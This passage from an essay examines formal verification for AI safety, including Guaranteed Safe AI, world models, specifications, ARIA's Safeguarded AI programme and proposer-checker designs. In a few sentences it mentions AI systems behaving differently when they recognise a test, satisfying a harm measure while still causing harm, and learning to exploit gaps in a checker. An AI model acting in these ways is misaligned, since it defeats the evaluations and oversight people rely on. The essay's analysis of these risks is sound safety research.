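A sample of inputs can still support an estimate of how often a system fails. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This overstates the evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of covering that distance without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3 million failure-free miles, because e⁻³ is about 0.05, and ruling out one failure per billion miles takes about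 3 billion.

These estimates also assume that the tests resemble the conditions of use. For example, human drivers might drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them. An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption by searching for inputs that make a system fail. A system that can recognise a test might also behave differently during it.

A statement that covers every input avoids this assumption, but many uses don't need one. Regulators, for example, approve medicines based on trial results, without proof that no patient will be harmed. A statement about every input is most needed where attackers choose the inputs, conditions will change, or even one failure is intolerable.

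Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to illustrate the value of theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But Dickson (2024) notes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that structural engineers' models give estimates, not guarantees. The bridge example therefore supports the value of understanding a system more strongly than it supports the claim that safety requires proof.

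### Where the explicit structure has to be

On the third step, *AI and World Models* (2026) says that people can prove useful properties of a world model only if it consists of symbolic AI or conventional software, not neural networks. This is too strong as a general rule, because the layer normalisation theorem and the limits on steepness apply to networks that contain no equation from physics, and verification tools can prove some properties of trained networks directly.

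In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for current tools to verify usefully. A proof that treated the network's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would be simpler, but it would not apply to the network that actually runs.

Proofs about a network are also limited in what they can cover. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without a model of the world, people can only verify relations between the network's inputs and outputs. For example, people could prove that a network never requests more than a certain braking force, but not that it never injures anyone, because injuries happen in the world and not in the network's output.

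A proof about outcomes needs an explicit account of the world, but the network that chooses the actions can stay opaque. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the rules of chess with a program that plays chess well. The rules are far simpler, and anyone who has them can check whether a move is legal without understanding how the program chose it. Builders therefore may not have to replace a learned system with a specified one if they can put its actions through a specified check before they take effect.

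### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call their family of approaches Guaranteed Safe AI. They rank several ways to build each of its three components by how much safety each way would provide.

| Component | What it supplies | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The effects of the system's outputs | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
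| Safety specification | The effects that people accept | Ordinary language, interpreted by another AI system | A formal definition of everything people want |
| Verifier | Evidence that the system meets the specification | Improvised tests | A proven bound on the chance of failure, short enough for people to check |

In the formal definition, the world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model m. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

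This guarantee has the same form as the pendulum's. Suppose a motor at the pivot applies a learned torque g = −v·N². The world model is θ″ = −ω₀² sin θ + g, and the specification is that the swing never gains energy. The verifier is the proof that the energy changes at the rate v·g = −v²N², which is never positive. If a gust of wind adds w to the acceleration, the true rate becomes −v²N² + v·w, which can be positive. The swing can then gain energy even though the proof is valid, because the world model omits the wind.

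A more cautious world model can allow for every gust up to, say, 0.3 in size without predicting any of them. The original motor then fails verification. A motor that applies

g = −v·N² − 0.3 · sign(v)

passes, where sign(v) is 1 or −1 depending on the direction of motion. The energy now changes at the rate −v²N² − 0.3|v| + v·w, and v·w is at most 0.3|v|. The caution has a cost, because the motor brakes just as hard on calm days. In a gust of 0.5, the swing can gain energy again.

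Dalrymple and colleagues also show how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved relative to it holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, that is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. For 99% over 10,000 steps, ε has to be about one in a million. People have to estimate ε from how well the model matches reality, because the proof does not determine it, and an estimate from familiar conditions may not hold in unfamiliar ones.

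They therefore recommend monitoring the system during use for signs that the world model is wrong. A car cannot switch off at speed, so it also needs a trustworthy backup controller that can bring it to a safe state. Operators can limit each authorisation to a short period as well, which keeps n small.

### Modelling an open world

Hatfield-Dodds objects that Guaranteed Safe AI moves the problem without solving it, because developers then have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

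Dickson illustrates the gap with Mars missions. Before the Perseverance rover landed in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

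Biology is harder. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict the effect of a new virus is to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Proponents' best reply to the demand for complete simulations is that a world model can leave the details open as long as it includes everything that might happen, as the model with gusts does. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, by requiring a system to be safe for every behaviour in a specified set. But a set wide enough to be safe may rule out every useful action. A car that had to allow for any pedestrian stepping out at any moment could hardly drive through a town.

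Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But this doesn't show that the models a verifier needs are possible. The dangerous system needs to predict the results of one plan, while a verifier has to bound the effects of every action it approves. The dangerous system's model could also be a network that nobody can inspect.

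Their most general reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage over leaving them hidden in training data, because outsiders can examine and challenge them. But stating an assumption does not make it more likely to be true. A test on a real road also includes effects that no engineer thought to put in a model.

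The dispute is partly about how much the proponents promise. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a commenter on Dickson's essay complains that Dickson attacks a much harder task. A machine could check for known pathogens by comparing each order with a list. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI agent that would verify whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a cautious bound, which does require much of the biology that Dickson considers out of reach.

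Learning the world model from data would save people from writing it, but *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains why learned models of this kind are not enough for a safety argument. They can learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers need to know how worsening visibility affects a particular car's safety. NeuralGCM had a similar problem when it learned to associate warm seas with a cold stratosphere. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys the field and likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

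*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and build a symbolic summary of it that tools can verify. The proposal is a research programme, not yet a working general method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda and describes them as still challenging to construct.

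### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to decide which outcomes to forbid. Dickson gives the example of misinformation. An authentic photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so a rule against false content would not catch it. The harm also depends on where the recipient posts the photograph and who sees it.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is difficult to specify. People can replace "harm" with something measurable, but a capable system may find ways to satisfy the measure while still doing harm. For instance, if a company measures harm by the number of complaints, a system could score well by making it hard to complain. Learning the specification from human choices is also difficult because many sets of preferences can explain the same choices, however many choices people record.

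They reply that a specification can be stricter than necessary, ruling out some safe actions along with all the unsafe ones. It can also apply to a whole system when nobody can specify the parts. Engineers have no formal definition of how a pedestrian looks to a camera, but they can define a collision by the positions of the car and the pedestrian. AI tools could also help people write better rules, for example by finding cases where two draft specifications conflict.

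The collision rule is a good specification, but a car that enforces it still relies on a network to locate the pedestrian. Strict rules work best where refusing a safe action does little harm. A DNA machine can reject a harmless order and send it to a person for review, but a chatbot that refused to say anything that might upset someone would be useless.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. Their approach depends more heavily on that statement being correct, though. Developers who train a model on a rough objective can watch what it does and adjust, but if they rely on a proof, any mistake in the specification carries over into every system they certify with it.

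AI tools do not yet write specifications reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies on agents built from language models, finds that translations from ordinary language into formal rules usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. A proof based on a mistranslation can give false assurance.

### Finding the proofs

Formal proofs used to take a lot of work. According to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified compiler, needed about 100,000 lines of proof.

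Verification also faces theoretical obstacles. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified versions of the task of a system verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. In a comment on Dickson's essay, one of the proponents Dickson criticises answers a similar objection about software by arguing that nobody has to verify arbitrary programs, because engineers can design programs that are easy to verify. This is a good answer for new software, but it doesn't help with a large network that has already been trained.

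The same commenter expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and progress has since exceeded that. ARIA cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, on which off-the-shelf language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one language, 44% in another and 27% in Lean, and later models are stronger. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected it to help much less with modelling and specification, which he considers the harder parts.

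As proofs become easier to produce, the specifications and assumptions they rely on matter more. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for ARIA's research programme, that trust becomes concentrated in these parts, so people have to audit them most carefully.

Dickson adds that a proof about a machine is useful only if the user's machine is the one the proof describes. A customer cannot easily rule out a hidden back door or manufacturing defect, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot see which system is answering. Ammann lists this as an open problem and suggests cryptographic methods that could help.

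### How ARIA changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a large practical test of these ideas. It has £59 million in funding and runs from 2024 to the end of 2027. Ammann, who now directs it, describes two original aims. One was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The other was to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

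In November 2025, the programme cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for this work. David Dalrymple, its director at the time, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would soon acquire many of the skills the programme had planned to fund. ARIA moved £18 million to software tools that help people and AI agents write and check formal models.

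ARIA later dropped a planned call for applications that control physical systems and chose cybersecurity as its first focus. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that rapid progress had disproved the agency's assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The call for proposals set out eight-week cycles: six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for an independent team to attack it, and one week to review the results. ARIA included the attackers because the specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may omit a real attack, or the hardware and software assumed to work in the proof may fail.

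Software is a favourable domain because people wrote its rules. An earlier American programme, HACMS, used formal methods to protect vehicle control systems, including one on a crewed helicopter, and the systems withstood determined attacks. The guarantees do not cover attacks that trick a person, exploit a badly configured system or measure a chip's physical emissions. ARIA estimates that attacks on software behaviour alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

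The change of course supports both sides of the debate. General models made formal proofs easier to produce, as the proponents hoped, but also removed the need for AI specialised for that purpose. The programme also started with the domain where world models are easiest to write, as its critics would have advised. Its longer-term targets still include energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

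### Letting an unconstrained model propose

The approach works best today in the design that Kong and colleagues recommend, where a network proposes answers and an exact checker tests them. This design requires a complete specification and a check that takes little compute.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. To find the factors of 8,051 by hand, someone might try dozens of divisions, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Mathematical proofs are also often easier to check than to find. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a small program, its kernel, can check every step. The check is the same whether a person or a network found the proof.

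Marra and colleagues give Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as an example of this division of labour. In July 2024, the company announced that AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with proofs that Lean had checked. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Someone still has to confirm that each translation means the same as the original problem, but the translation is usually far shorter than the proof.

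Checking proofs makes the accepted ones certain, but it doesn't make the model that finds them more predictable. Nobody can tell in advance whether the model will solve the next problem, how long it will take or which of several valid proofs it will return. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a user needs 1/p attempts on average. On unfamiliar problems, p may fall to zero, and the system then returns no answer. A mathematician can tolerate that, but a self-driving car needs some action at every moment, so its builders have to supply a safe default.

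The certainty also depends on an exact checker. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also lets through 1% of the wrong ones. If a share p of the proposals is right, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

0.01(1 − p) / (p + 0.01(1 − p))

This is 0.1% when 90% of the proposals are right, 8% when 10% are right and 50% when 1% are right. An imperfect checker that works well on familiar problems can therefore become unreliable on hard ones, because the proposals get worse. Training a model to pass the checker adds to the problem if the model learns to exploit gaps in the checker. Dalrymple therefore prefers proofs to test cases, because a proof has to cover every case.

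An exact checker can still accept a useless answer if the specification omits a requirement. Suppose the specification for a list-sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 would pass. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Actions in the world are harder to check than finished answers, because their effects depend on what happens next. The review *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. Checks during operation are the most mature of the methods it reviews, but their guarantees cover only one step or a short period.

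### The case for general models

General models with little built-in structure have improved very quickly. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit on its own, work that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. If he is right, a company that restricts itself to specified components will lose to competitors that don't, and someone will still have to manage the risks of the learned systems.

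The structure built into a model can also be wrong, as when the model conserves energy but the real pendulum loses it to friction. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints can make a model perform worse, and that the benefits of structure in a new setting depend on whether the knowledge behind it still holds there. They cite successes outside the training distribution on well-defined tasks, such as adding longer numbers than those in training or predicting the best moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more disks.

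Their November 2026 review also rejects three common reasons for dismissing neurosymbolic AI, which combines networks with logic or other symbolic methods:

- *The symbolic part must be differentiable.* Training only needs a signal for adjusting the network. For example, a logic program can correct the network's symbols until they fit the rules, and the network can then train on the corrected symbols.
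- *The symbols must be statistically independent.* Some models assume this for convenience, but others represent the links between symbols directly.
- *The methods cannot scale.* Exact reasoning can take exponential time in the worst case, but approximations have worked on protein design problems with several thousand interacting amino acids.

These answers show that such systems are feasible. They are not evidence that adding symbols would make a general model safer or more capable.

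Marra and colleagues note that leading general models call solvers and proof checkers while they work, and that developers use the same tools to provide feedback in training. A model with little internal structure can therefore still produce some answers that an exact tool has verified.

Rapid progress does not by itself rebut the argument for guarantees. A higher average score shows that a model fails less often on the kinds of task tested, but its failure rate under other conditions, or against an attacker, can remain unknown.

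But much of what people want from AI has no formal specification, so specified components are not a complete alternative to training and testing. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a household robot that cleans, fetches things and never harms anyone. Its builders could prove a limit on the force of its arm, but they have no formula for whether an old letter on the floor is rubbish or a keepsake. For that, they have to rely on training, testing and having the robot ask before it throws things away.
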